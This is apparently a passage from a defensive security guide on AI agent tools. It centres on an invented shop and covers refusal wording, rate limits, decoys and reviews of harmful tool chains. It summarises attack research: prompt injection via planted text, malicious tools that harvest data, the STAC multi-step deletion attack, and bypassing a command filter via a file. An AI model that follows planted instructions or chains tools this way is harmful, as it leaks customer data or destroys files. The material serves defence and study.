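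To be safe, the auditor has to refuse some harmless questions. If Ana had placed the £90 order, the second answer would have exposed nobody, but the auditor would still have refused to give it. Known limits on the data lead to more refusals. If every order had to be at least £10, an answer of £10 would reveal that all the orders in the group were exactly £10, so a strict auditor would have to refuse even the first question. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes an auditor that works out what each refusal revealed and takes that into account when judging later questions. Another option Shmatikov lists is adding random noise to the answers, which can work for sales totals but not for vouchers, since the checkout must either accept or reject a code.

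The same idea gives a test for an agent's tools. A tool passes if someone who knows the rules and the caller's own data, but none of the stored secrets, could predict every refusal. The shop's read_record tool passes if it refuses every identifier except that of the customer in the conversation. It fails if it replies "restricted" for other customers and "not found" for unused identifiers, because the choice of reply depends on the customer list. ARM's refusal to open the password file passes because it depends only on the path.

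A validation tool's purpose is to reveal something the caller doesn't know, but its owner can still make sure that each "no" reveals nothing else.

### Wording, order and timing

The simplest measure is to return the same message for every kind of failure. Google's *Authorization checks*, a design rule for programming interfaces, requires the same error whenever a caller lacks permission. The text should resemble "Permission {p} denied on resource {r} (or it might not exist)." The words in parentheses keep the message true whether or not the resource exists.

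Websites often disguise a refusal in another way. The standard response to a forbidden request is code 403, but a server may instead send 404, which means "not found", to hide that the page exists, according to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers. Google decided against this because people were confused when they first got "not found" and then, once they had enough permission, "permission denied". It also made faults harder to trace. The objection applies at least as much to agents, because a model that reads "not found" may conclude that an order was deleted and tell the customer so, or start searching for it elsewhere.

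A suitable message for the shop would be "This code can't be used on this order", whether the code is malformed, unused, expired or assigned to somebody else. The tool should send the agent only that sentence and log the precise reason. Google Cloud includes a unique identifier and a link to a troubleshooting page in its permission errors, and the shop could likewise give customers a reference number for its staff to look up. The number should be random, because a separate series for expired codes would reveal the reason.

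An attacker who submits a live code still finds out that it works, even if every refusal has the same wording. Uniform wording removes hints that would make guessing easier, but it doesn't make guessing harder than it would be without those hints.

The order of the checks also affects what a refusal reveals. Google requires services to check authorisation before they validate anything else in the request. If read_record checked the identifier first, a stranger could learn from its errors which identifiers were well formed and which belonged to customers. With authorisation first, the stranger would get the same refusal each time. If a service can't check permission for an item because the item doesn't exist, Google's rule is to check whether the caller may read the collection that would contain it, and to reply "not found" only to those who may. The shop's staff could therefore find out that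 a record doesn't exist without the same error being shown to customers.

Other tools can still reveal what a refusal hides. Google gives the example of a user who is allowed to create items in a collection but not to read them. If callers choose their own identifiers, an error about a duplicate reveals that the item already exists. Google still recommends that each operation check only its own permissions, because coordinating checks across operations is complicated and prone to leaks. The shop can avoid this leak by generating the identifiers itself.

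Long random identifiers also make refusals less informative, because an attacker who can't guess an identifier can't ask about it. The permission check is still necessary, since an agent may show an identifier to anyone who asks, as the fictional travel agent Varda did.

Identical messages can still arrive at different speeds. Suppose check_voucher rejects a malformed code at once but takes 20 milliseconds to look up a well-formed one. A program that calls the tool directly could notice the difference after a few tries, but a customer in a chat would find it much harder because the model's response time varies far more. If it typically varies by a second, the customer would need about 20,000 timed replies of each kind before the difference in the averages was twice its statistical error, which is more work than finding a live voucher by blind guessing.

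Equal timing therefore matters most for tools that outside programs can call directly and for agents that can run code and time their own calls. The tool can do the same database lookup for every request or hold each reply until a fixed time has passed. In a chat, longer delays are a bigger concern, because the customer may notice a difference of several seconds if the model retries after one kind of error and gives up after another. Uniform error wording also reduces this difference, because the model receives the same message in both cases.

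A shop can also remove the standalone validation tool, check_voucher. The agent would then submit a code only as part of a real order, which leaves a clearer record and takes more effort per guess. For many tasks, a better replacement is a tool that lists the logged-in customer's vouchers, because the agent can then choose one without submitting a guess. For messages, the agent could ask to write to "the courier for this order" and let the server fill in the address. These two changes don't cover every case, since customers will still type codes from printed leaflets and staff sometimes need to write to a new supplier.

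### What an honest agent loses

Each of these measures also withholds information from agents that have made an innocent mistake. Tiffany and colleagues instead designed Sapien, their engine for enforcing a policy written for each task, to explain its refusals. It tells the agent which argument failed which condition and returns the condition's source code. The agent also has the whole policy in its context from the start. Tiffany and colleagues expect this to help when the policy wrongly blocks a legitimate step, or when a planted instruction has misled the agent and the refusal prompts it to return to the user's task.

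How well agents recovered from refusals depended on the task. In 108 long office and software tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, Sapien refused 233 calls, and the agent resolved 84% of the refusals within one retry. In the shorter tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal. There, Sapien had mostly blocked the one change that the task required, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test a version with terse refusals, so the figures don't show how much the detail helped. Even a successful retry adds a delay, since each new proposal took between 4 and 11 seconds on average.

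Sapien can be this open because its refusals largely pass the prediction test. The policy comes from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and its conditions refer to results that the agent has already seen. An agent with the policy in its context could therefore predict most refusals. The exceptions are conditions that a language model judges, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A hijacked agent could keep rewording its email until the model approved it, and knowing the exact question put to the model would make this easier.

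Copying Sapien's messages into a system with different rules could be a serious mistake. If the shop's condition for send_message contained the list of 40 permitted domains, returning its source code would hand over the entire allowlist after one refused message. How much an error can safely explain therefore depends on what the rule refers to:

| Refused call | What the rule depends on | Safe reply to the agent |
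|---|---|---|
| send_message with no text | The tool's published schema | Which argument is missing |
| read_record for another customer | Who is logged in | That only the current customer's record is available, whether or not the other exists |
| send_message to a domain outside the allowlist | The confidential list | That the agent can't write to this address, with no list or suggestions |
| check_voucher with a code that isn't live | The voucher database | That the code can't be used, with no reason |

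The last row is hardest on honest customers, who most often need to know whether they mistyped the code. The shop can help by ending each code with a check character, calculated from the other characters by a public rule. Most typing errors break the rule, so the tool can report "please check for a typing mistake" without consulting the database. Anyone can work out that reply from the rule, so it reveals nothing about which vouchers are live. An attacker can also calculate the check character, so it doesn't make guessing harder.

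## Setting rate limits and call budgets

A rate limit caps the number of calls someone can make in a given period, such as 20 a day. A call budget caps the total for one task, session or account, however slowly the calls arrive. Both force an attacker to spend more time or use more accounts, but neither reduces what each answer reveals. They help only if an attack needs many more calls than honest use does.

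An attacker who knows only the format of the shop's vouchers needs about 13,493 guesses on average, while one who also knows the three letter pairs needs about 60.

### Three ways to count calls over time

Suppose the shop allows each account 20 voucher checks a day. With a fixed window, the server keeps one counter per account, adds one for each call it allows, refuses calls once the counter reaches 20, and resets it at midnight. This takes very little storage. But a customer can make 20 checks just before midnight and 20 just after, so 40 calls may arrive within minutes. An informed attacker has about a 29% chance of finding a live code in 20 guesses and a 49% chance in 40.

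A sliding window removes this loophole. The server stores the time of every call it allows. When a new call arrives, the server discards times more than 24 hours old and allows the call if fewer than 20 remain, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 20 checks.

Storing the time of every call can take a lot of space when limits are high. A common shortcut is to keep only the totals for today and yesterday and assume that yesterday's calls were evenly spread. At 6 a.m., three-quarters of yesterday still falls within the last 24 hours. An account with 16 calls yesterday and 5 today would have an estimated total of 5 + 0.75 × 16 = 17, which leaves 3 calls under a limit of 20.

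A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-run rate. Each account has a bucket of tokens, each call uses one, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r per hour, an account can make at most B + rT calls in T hours. A bucket of 5 that gains a token every 90 minutes allows at most 5 + 16 = 21 calls in a day. Allowing bursts suits customers, who tend to try a few spellings quickly and then stop.

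With any of these methods, the server must check and update the count in one indivisible step, because an agent can propose several calls at once. If the server reads a count of 19 for each of ten calls before raising it for any of them, all ten will pass.

### Typical settings applied to voucher guessing

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that controls agents' access to an application. Its reference software allows 240 requests per 60 seconds. The paper describes this as a fixed window, but its formula counts the requests accepted in the 60 seconds before each call, so it is a sliding window. Refused requests don't count, so an agent that keeps calling while blocked doesn't prolong the block.

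OpenPort's limit would delay an uninformed attacker by 56 minutes. An informed attacker could send all 60 guesses at once, or spread them evenly over 15 seconds. A single agent might never reach the limit, because language models are slow. The fastest average that Tiffany and colleagues measured for a retry was one call every four seconds. At that rate, 13,493 guesses would take 15 hours, so the limit would matter only if the agent made calls in parallel or the attacker ran many conversations.

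A limit this generous is better suited to stopping runaway loops and preventing server overload. Zhu and colleagues themselves call rate limits "necessary but insufficient".

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor instead limits each tool to 100 calls per session. An uninformed attacker has less than a 1% chance of finding a live voucher in one session, compared with 81% for an informed attacker. The uninformed attacker would need about 135 sessions to find one, which is a serious obstacle only if starting a session is difficult, and in a customer chat it may take one click.

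Agent frameworks often set a tighter budget for each user message, usually 5 to 20 tool calls according to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). At 20 calls per message, an informed attacker would need only three messages.

A limit of 20 failed checks a day per account is much stricter. Its effect is easiest to measure in account-days, where one account-day is one account used for one day:

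| Limit | Uninformed attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 240 calls a minute | 56 minutes | No delay, or 15 seconds at an even pace |
| 100 calls per tool and session | 135 sessions | Usually 1 session |
| 20 failed checks a day per account | 675 account-days | 3 account-days |

### What to count

The simplest rule counts every call, but it penalises agents that repeat calls for legitimate reasons. For example, an agent that rechecks the same valid code each time the customer changes the basket uses up its allowance without revealing anything new.

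Counting only failed calls works well for vouchers, because most honest customers have a real code, while even an informed attacker fails 59 times out of 60. It works less well for check_recipient, because an attacker who guesses that the shop uses the ten largest couriers could confirm all ten without a failed call.

Counting distinct values usually measures what a tool has revealed better than counting every call, since repeating a query gives the same answer. The server can store a keyed hash of each value, a scrambled form that it can compare but not easily reverse, and count only new ones. It should convert codes to a standard form before hashing them, so that a customer who types ab1234 and then AB1234 uses only one attempt. For the shop, it is sensible to count distinct failed codes for check_voucher and distinct domains for check_recipient.

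If a tool accepts a list, the limit must apply to the values in it. Otherwise, one call could test a thousand vouchers.

A validation tool can reveal a lot if it has no effective rate limit. WhatsApp, for example, tells users which numbers in their address books belong to WhatsApp accounts, so anyone can use it to test phone numbers. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) at the University of Vienna report that they checked more than 100 million numbers an hour without being blocked and found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp introduced stricter limits after they reported the problem.

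Few people have more than a few thousand contacts. Even with a cap of 10,000 distinct numbers a day per account, a single account would have needed 10,000 days to check as many numbers as that search did in an hour.

### Whose allowance to charge

OpenPort requires a rate limit for each combination of access key and network address. In the shop, the agent's calls all come from the shop's server and probably use one key, so all customers would share one limit of 240 requests a minute. A thief guessing at full speed would use up that limit for everyone. If the thief instead stole the key and used it from 100 addresses, each address would get 240 requests a minute.

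Zhu and colleagues recommend additional quotas for each application, customer organisation and tool, but don't require them. For the shop, the natural choice is a quota for each logged-in customer. The harness should attach the customer's identity to each call, because a hijacked model could put someone else's name in the call's arguments.

Callers who don't log in can be limited by network address. Snowflake's developers considered this for their tool, which helps people get around internet censorship, but decided against it. Snowflake connects users to the Tor anonymity network through volunteers' computers, called proxies. A central server, the broker, gives each user a proxy's address, and a censor can pose as a user to collect these addresses and block them.

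Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, used two deliberately slow clients to collect proxy addresses from Snowflake. One waited at least a second between requests and the other at least ten. The clients found more than 21,000 addresses in 48 days. In a simulation, 32 attackers who each made one request a second found 95% of all proxies within 30 days. Two attackers found 71%, so even a sixteenfold cut in requests left most of the list exposed.

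Chen and colleagues give several reasons for not limiting users by address:

- Honest users often need several attempts before they reach a working proxy.
- Many people can share one public address.
- Some requests arrive through intermediaries that hide the user's address, and an attacker can fake the information that might recover it.

The simulation also showed that changing the secret helps. When proxies came and went at four times the normal rate, the attackers found slightly more of them, but many of the addresses on their list were out of date. As a result, blocking caused 31% of users' requests to fail at first, down from 86%. Short-lived vouchers would similarly expire in a thief's stockpile, but they wouldn't slow a thief who needs just one live code, because new codes keep replacing the old ones.

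A limit also fails if callers can easily create new identities. SecureDNA lets DNA manufacturers screen orders against a confidential database of hazardous sequences. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) explains that the system counts the sequences submitted under each access token over the previous 24 hours, but that manufacturers issue these tokens to themselves, which weakens any limit tied to a token.

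SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that its main defence is auditing. Software alerts staff to unusual activity, and staff can then revoke the credentials involved. Sherman and colleagues couldn't assess how well this works because the software isn't public. An auditor can respond to a rise in total traffic even if no single identity exceeds its limit.

A limit on guesses should count every attempt against the same secret, wherever it is made, as card payments show. In *Does the Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief, Emms and van Moorsel (2017) of Newcastle University studied 389 popular shopping sites. Many limited wrong entries, but a thief could get around the limits by spreading guesses across sites. Because the sites asked for different details, a thief could also find a card's expiry date first and then its security code. This took at most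 60 guesses for the date and 1,000 for the code, instead of 60,000 for both together. Mastercard's network detected guesses spread across sites after fewer than ten attempts, but Visa's did not at the time.

A card network can see attempts from every site, and the shop's voucher database similarly receives checks from the agent, the website and the phone app. The shop should therefore limit failed checks across the whole voucher list. If honest customers cause 300 failed checks a day and the shop takes action at 1,000, attackers can make about 700 guesses a day, however many accounts they have. On average, informed attackers would find 12 vouchers a day and uninformed ones one every 19 days.

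A list-wide limit caps the shop's expected losses, which account limits alone can't do. But a vandal could use up the 700 guesses just to stop everyone else from checking vouchers. When the total reaches 1,000, the shop could instead require customers to submit codes with an order.

### Counting calls under the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the details of rate limiting to server owners. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires servers to "Rate limit tool invocations" but doesn't specify a number, time period or unit, or whose calls to add together. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), used the same wording.

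The July revision also made the protocol stateless, which means each request carries everything the server needs to process it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this change alongside the removal of sessions. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, so companies can add copies as traffic grows.

A rate limit is unreliable when each copy of a server keeps its own count in memory. If a load balancer spreads calls over ten copies and each allows 20 checks, the caller can get 200. The copies need a shared counter, or a gateway in front of them has to count the calls. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, for example, has an option to keep rate-limit counts in an external store.

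Servers also need another way to identify callers. The revision's draft text on the Model Context Protocol website forbids servers from treating a connection as a session, since one connection may carry requests from several conversations. Clients should, but don't have to, state their name and version with each request, and an attacker could make up a new name each time. The remaining options are the access credentials sent with each request or an identity that the shop's own harness supplies.

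A server that needs to keep information between calls can issue a handle, an identifier that the agent includes in later calls. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a shopping basket. A limit of 20 checks per basket would be easy to evade because the agent could create another basket, so the limit should apply to the account that creates the baskets.

The specification also tells servers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that planted instructions could be used to steal a handle. If the server counted calls by handle without checking who sent them, the thief could use up the victim's allowance.

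Gateways can now count calls to each tool more easily. According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, requests sent over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a rate limiter can read it without opening the request body. But the name doesn't show which voucher code the agent submitted or whether that code was live. Although a server can have the client copy an argument into another header, the specification advises against this for passwords and other sensitive values, which should include voucher codes. The voucher tool itself is therefore the best place to count distinct failures.

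Some repeated requests are unavoidable. If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again with a new identifier. A server may also pause a call to ask for more information, and the client then repeats the original request with the answer attached. In both cases, a limit on all calls would count an honest agent's request twice, but a limit on distinct values would count it once.

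OpenPort handles repeated actions with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a client retries. If the server has already carried out the action, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action. The shop could use these keys to avoid counting retries, but only if the arguments also match. Otherwise, an attacker could keep guesses from being counted by using the same key for all of them.

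### Limits for anonymous callers

Services that don't want to track people can use anonymous rate-limiting credentials. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe such a system and compare it with earlier ones. The basic method, with a limit of 20 requests a day, is as follows:

1. The service checks a person's identity once and issues a secret credential.
2. For each request, the system combines the secret with the date and a number from 1 to 20 to produce a random-looking token.
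3. The service accepts the request if the credential is valid and the token hasn't appeared before that day.

Each person can obtain only 20 different tokens a day. The service can detect a repeated token but can't link different tokens to the same person.

The system must also confirm that the credential is valid and the number is no higher than 20 without revealing who the person is. Earlier schemes such as ARC and Scrappy use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Checking these proofs takes a lot of computation, so a flood of requests could overwhelm the service. Privacy Pass is faster, but people lose their anonymity if the organisations that run it share information.

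STAR performs the check inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the server's owner can't inspect. In tests, it handled about 13,900 requests per second on each processor core and was about 28 times faster than ARC and Scrappy. Users must trust the hardware, and Akama and colleagues don't consider direct attacks on it. They also assume that the identity check stops anyone from registering many times, so STAR doesn't solve the problem of multiple accounts.

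Anonymity makes counting less precise. STAR uses up a token for every request, whether or not the voucher is live. The service also can't link 20 failed guesses to one person, which makes the pattern harder to investigate. For the shop, anonymous credentials might suit visitors who check out as guests, but they offer little benefit for customers who have already logged in. Chen and colleagues suggest them as a possible defence for Snowflake, where privacy matters more.

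### What happens at the limit

The usual response to a call over the limit is to refuse it and say when the caller may try again. OpenPort returns HTTP code 429 ("too many requests") with a fixed error code and, ideally, a waiting time. It checks the limit before running the tool, so a refused call has no side effects. If the reply gives no waiting time, the client should double its wait after each refusal (exponential backoff). It should also add a small random delay so that blocked clients don't all retry at once.

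A language model may not follow these rules. If it reads "limit reached", it might try a different code, or call send_message to test a domain that it can no longer test with check_recipient. The harness should block further calls itself until the waiting period ends. The message to the model can be simple: "Voucher checks are unavailable until tomorrow. Continue without a voucher or offer to contact staff."

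A refusal based only on how many calls the caller has made reveals nothing about the vouchers. But if the shop counts failures, displaying the remaining attempts can leak information. For example, if a tool accepts a code without showing whether it is live, but the counter drops only for codes that aren't, an attacker can use the counter to tell which codes are live.

Instead of refusing, the shop could slow down its replies, ask the customer to confirm their identity, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. It could also keep replying "this code can't be used" without looking the code up, which would make an attacker waste guesses on codes that might be valid. But an honest customer with a real voucher would get the same false answer, so an open refusal is fairer.

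Before choosing a limit, the shop can spend a few weeks recording how many distinct failed codes each customer submits and which customers a limit of 5, 10 or 20 would have stopped. The records may include attackers, so a high count doesn't necessarily reflect legitimate use. Staff who test printed vouchers may need hundreds of checks a day, and giving them a separate account with a higher limit is safer than raising the limit for everyone.

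### Decoy entries

A decoy entry is a value that no honest user should submit. The shop could set aside some voucher codes, give them to nobody and alert staff whenever somebody checks one. This can reveal an attacker who stays below every limit.

Suppose the shop adds 4,500 decoys under the three letter pairs that its 500 live vouchers use. Decoys would then outnumber live codes nine to one, so an attacker, informed or not, would have a 90% chance of hitting a decoy before a live code. An informed attacker would hit the first decoy within 7 guesses on average, while an uninformed one would need about 1,500.

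Customers will sometimes hit decoys by mistake, but decoys can be chosen so that mistyping one digit of a live code never produces one. Each live code has 36 others that differ from it by one digit, so the 500 live vouchers have at most 18,000 between them. Excluding those and the live codes leaves at least 11,500 of the 30,000 codes under the three pairs, which is more than enough for 4,500 decoys. Someone who invents a code under one of these pairs still has a 15% chance of hitting a decoy. A single hit should therefore prompt a closer look, and several from one account would be strong evidence of guessing.

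The tool should return the same response for a decoy code as for any unused code. If the shop locked the account immediately, the attacker would learn which code was the decoy and could avoid it with the next account. A silent alert gives staff time to find related accounts before locking the account.

Decoys can also protect an allowlist. The shop could register a domain that sounds like a small supplier's, add it to the allowlist and never use it. A message to that domain would be a strong sign that somebody had obtained the list or taken control of the agent. Decoys work better against a leaked list than against guessing, because an attacker who guesses well-known company names would probably never try the decoy domain.

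### Attacks that stay within the limits

An attacker can get around a per-account limit on guesses by buying more accounts. Suppose a fake account costs 10p, a voucher is worth £20, and the shop allows each account 20 failed guesses a day. An uninformed attacker willing to wait a month needs about 23 accounts, costing £2.30, to find one voucher. If the shop also limits each account to 60 failures over its lifetime, a budget that staff can renew for genuine customers, the attacker needs about 225 accounts. These cost £22.50, which is more than the voucher is worth.

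The informed attacker still needs only about one account and 10p. The attack uses so few calls that any limit loose enough to allow honest mistakes would barely affect it, so the shop would have to issue longer, random codes instead. For an allowlist, even one call may be enough.

An attacker can also get the identities through prompt injection, since every customer whose conversation the planted text reaches has a separate allowance. All the guesses would still count toward the voucher list's overall limit, provided every check goes through the same database.

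Limits have the least effect when an attack needs only one or two calls. One call to a deletion tool could destroy a whole database, and leaking a customer's address takes two. A budget can still reduce the scale of a leak. If the agent can read at most 20 records a day, an attacker can't copy thousands overnight, but the limit doesn't protect the first 20 customers.

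## Finding the tool combinations that can do harm

Stopping an attack that needs only two calls depends on knowing which tools are dangerous together. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives examples such as a file reader followed by a web client, or a database query followed by an email.

To review the tools together, the defender first labels each one by what it reads, changes and sends out. The defender then looks for paths from sensitive or untrusted data to an action that is irreversible or sends something out. Security analysts call the start of such a path a source and the end a sink.

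### Labelling the shop's four tools

For the invented shop, the labels fit in a small table:

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Sends out |
|---|---|---|---|
| check_voucher | Which voucher codes are live | Nothing | Nothing |
| check_recipient | Which domains the shop permits | Nothing | Nothing |
| read_record | Personal data, and delivery notes written by customers | Nothing | Nothing |
| send_message | Nothing | Nothing | Text to an outside address, with no way to recall it |

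The read_record tool is a source in two ways, because it returns both personal data and delivery notes that may contain planted instructions.

Four tools make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. The order matters, because reading a record and then sending a message can leak the record, while sending first and reading afterwards can't. For each pair, the reviewer asks whether the first call could supply something the second one uses, or make the second one more harmful:

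| First call | Then check_voucher | Then check_recipient | Then read_record | Then send_message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check_voucher | – | No link | No link | Live codes leave the shop |
| check_recipient | No link | – | No link | The allowlist leaves the shop |
| read_record | Planted text prompts a voucher search | Planted text prompts an allowlist search | – | Personal data leaves the shop |
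| send_message | No link | No link | No link | – |

Five of the 12 pairs have a harmful link. Joining the links gives five paths that end in send_message. Three take two calls. The other two start with planted text in a delivery note, pass through one of the checking tools and send the results in a message. An attacker who can't see the agent's replies could use one of these longer paths to steal vouchers.

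The reviewer can then ask which links the shop's work requires. The agent has to read an order before it writes to the courier, so that link must stay, and the shop needs a rule about when to allow it. But the agent does not need check_recipient, because send_message checks the same allowlist. Removing check_recipient leaves six pairs and three paths to send_message.

The grid leaves out two things that a full review should cover. One is the agent's reply, which is also a sink if the user may be malicious. The other is the danger of calling the same tool more than once. For example, the shop's reporting tool can expose one customer's spending through its totals for two groups.

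### Why listing every sequence fails

An organisation with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of tools, so one with 600 tools has 359,400. A person who spent a minute reviewing each pair would need almost 6,000 hours. The number of longer sequences grows much faster. An agent with 20 tools has only 380 ordered pairs, but it can make 20⁶ = 64 million different sequences of six calls.

A language model can do the checking more cheaply. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and cost of running its system, SCAN-MCP, on a server with 22 tools. Assessing an ordered pair took 0.44 seconds and cost $0.00041, while assessing a longer chain took 1.23 seconds and cost $0.0015. At those rates, checking 380 pairs would take less than three minutes and cost $0.16. The 359,400 pairs would take about 44 hours and cost $147, but the 64 million sequences would take two and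 a half years and cost $96,000.

It therefore makes sense to check pairs and build longer chains from the results. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a system for attacking agents in tests. The system records each tool's effects and the conditions it needs to run, then links two tools if an effect of one could satisfy a condition of the other. It follows these links to form longer sequences. The second call in a link may still fail because the path doesn't meet its other conditions, so somebody has to test the paths.

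Most arbitrary sequences of tool calls are useless to an attacker. *Firefly* (2026) presents a system that generates practice tasks for agents from real tools. When an early version picked tools at random, the output of one call was never usable as the input of the next. Its developers then had a language model judge which tools could follow which, and this produced about 83,000 usable pairs, with an average of 88 possible successors per tool. There are still too many chains to list in full, since 88 choices at each step give about 680,000 four-call chains from a single starting tool, but a security review can ignore any chain that doesn't run from a source to a sink.

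Other systems reduce the work further by discarding tools or pairs early. *AgentRaft* (2026) compares the tools' declared inputs and outputs, drops pairs that could never pass data, and has a language model check the rest. The comparison removes fewer pairs when most arguments are plain text, because almost any output then seems to fit. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) instead limits the number of sinks. It counts a tool as a sink only if the tool's inputs can influence the risky operation, which excludes a tool that always runs the same command.

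### What searches of real tools found

Zha and colleagues describe a link between tools that a simple filter could miss. A server offers one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool blocks commands containing forbidden words, but it doesn't check the files that a command runs. An agent can therefore write a forbidden command into a file and then run it. Neither tool calls the other in the code, and the dangerous text passes through the disk rather than through the first tool's reply.

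SCAN-MCP looks for such links in five steps:

1. It finds the code behind each tool.
2. A language model labels the sources and sinks in that code.
3. For every ordered pair, the model judges whether the first tool could pass data to the second, including through a file or database, or could satisfy a condition that the second needs.
4. A program keeps paths of up to four tools that start with untrusted input, pass data at least once and end in a dangerous operation.
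5. The model proposes specific calls for each remaining path and predicts their effect, which a person can then test on an isolated machine.

Zha and colleagues ran the system on 10,121 MCP servers and got 8,422 reports of harmful chains, most of them unconfirmed. They tested the reports from a random sample of 100 servers by hand. Of the 20 reported chains, 19 worked, and these came from nine servers. They then ran the last tool in each working chain alone, from the same starting state, and it never produced the harmful effect. This is good evidence that the harm came from the combination.

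The filters removed many false alarms but also some real chains. Without them, SCAN-MCP reported 96 chains in the same sample, of which 27 worked, so the full system missed at least eight working chains. The results may not apply to large servers, because servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all the chain reports but none of the 20 that the researchers tested.

SCAN-MCP examines each server separately, but an agent may connect to several. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied combinations across servers. It labelled tools that can bring in outside text, read private data or send text out. An attacker who plants instructions to steal data needs all three abilities. The researchers ran tools from 1,360 servers and confirmed that 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send text out. These are probably undercounts, because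 about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

Only two servers offered all three abilities, so a review of one server at a time would find few complete paths. An agent connected to three ordinary servers might still have a complete path. There are about 37 million ways to choose one tool of each kind, but a defender only needs to check whether the same agent has all three labels among its tools.

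Labelling is also quick when a language model does it first and people check its answers. Working only from the tools' descriptions, a model found 98% of the risky abilities that human reviewers identified, and 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct. Checking took people an average of 21 seconds per tool, so 600 tools would take three and a half hours at that rate.

A tool combination with all three labels makes data theft possible but not certain. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains and tried each one ten times with a coding agent that ran tools without asking for approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined tools with unrelated purposes, including one for work plans and one for music collections. In another test with a single chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked no data, while DeepSeek-R1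 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts.

### When one of the tools is malicious

The tools discussed so far have all been benign. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from a February 2026 security conference, studies agents whose toolset includes a malicious tool. In cross-tool harvesting, the malicious tool gets the agent to call it just before or after a benign one, and collects data that the benign tool uses or produces. In cross-tool polluting, it alters that data instead.

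The attack works because the model chooses tools based on their descriptions. An attacker can describe a malicious tool as preparing the input for a popular tool or checking its output. In one demonstration, a video search tool took its keywords and the number of results as a comma-separated list. The malicious tool was described as a way to build this list. It built the list correctly, but it could also replace the keywords or record the user's searches.

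The researchers tested 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular software collections for building agents. For at least 75% of them, an automatically generated malicious tool could insert itself into the agent's work. Harvesting succeeded against 72% of those tools and polluting against 68%, each about half of the 66. The attacker must first get the malicious tool into the agent's toolset, which is plausible because developers often import tools in bundles and some public collections don't vet what people upload.

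Suppose the invented shop adds a tool called format_address, run by an outside company. According to its description, couriers need addresses in a standard format, so the agent would pass customers' names and addresses to it. The data leaves the shop as soon as the agent makes the call, and the allowlist in send_message never applies. A reviewer should therefore label every tool run by an outsider as one that sends data out, regardless of its description.

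A malicious tool can also load its description from a remote server, so the text may change after the review. The shop should keep a copy of the description it approved and repeat the review if the text changes. Adding a fifth tool raises the number of ordered pairs from 12 to 20, but only the eight new pairs need checking.

### Attacks built from harmless requests

A path between tools matters more if an agent will follow it when a user asks for one step at a time. In *STAC*, Li and colleagues describe an attack that destroys a document. The attacker asks the agent to compress the file to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. Finally, the attacker asks the agent to clean up old archives, and the agent deletes every ZIP file, including the last copy of the document.

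A search for leaks would miss this chain because no data leaves the system. The useful label here is the one for what each tool changes, since an ordinary clean-up tool can destroy something irreplaceable once the original is gone.

STAC produces such attacks automatically. A language model called the generator plans two to six tool calls. Only the last is meant to be harmful. A verifier runs the calls in the test environment and repairs any that fail. For the calls before the last, another model writes innocent-sounding user messages that would lead to them. These messages, with the calls and their results, become a conversation history that the target agent never took part in. A planner then has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, and it adapts to each reply.

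Li and colleagues built 483 attacks and tried them on agents based on eight models. On average, the attacks reached the attacker's goal in 80.0% of attempts after the planner's first turn and 91.2% after the third. The success rate exceeded 90% for seven of the models. It was 77.8% for the eighth, Magistral Small, partly because that model sometimes failed to carry out the task. Outright refusals were rare, at about 1% on the final turn.

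On 390 of the attacks, the full method with its invented history succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single request with no history. Agents therefore often took the harmful last step without any preparation. Some of the difference may come from extra tries, because the full method got up to three and the single request got one.

In these tests, the attacker knew all the tools and the data behind them. Success was much lower on real MCP tools for files and web browsing, where the attacker saw only the tool schemas and had to discover the rest. Across 32 matched tasks with GPT-4.1, the full method succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a planner without prepared chains. The 35.5% figure is more relevant than the earlier results for judging the risk from an outsider, though it comes from few tasks and one model.

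Li and colleagues then added defences to the agent's instructions. The table shows the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 after each of the planner's turns:

| Defence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with special characters | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user's requests add up to | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
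| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
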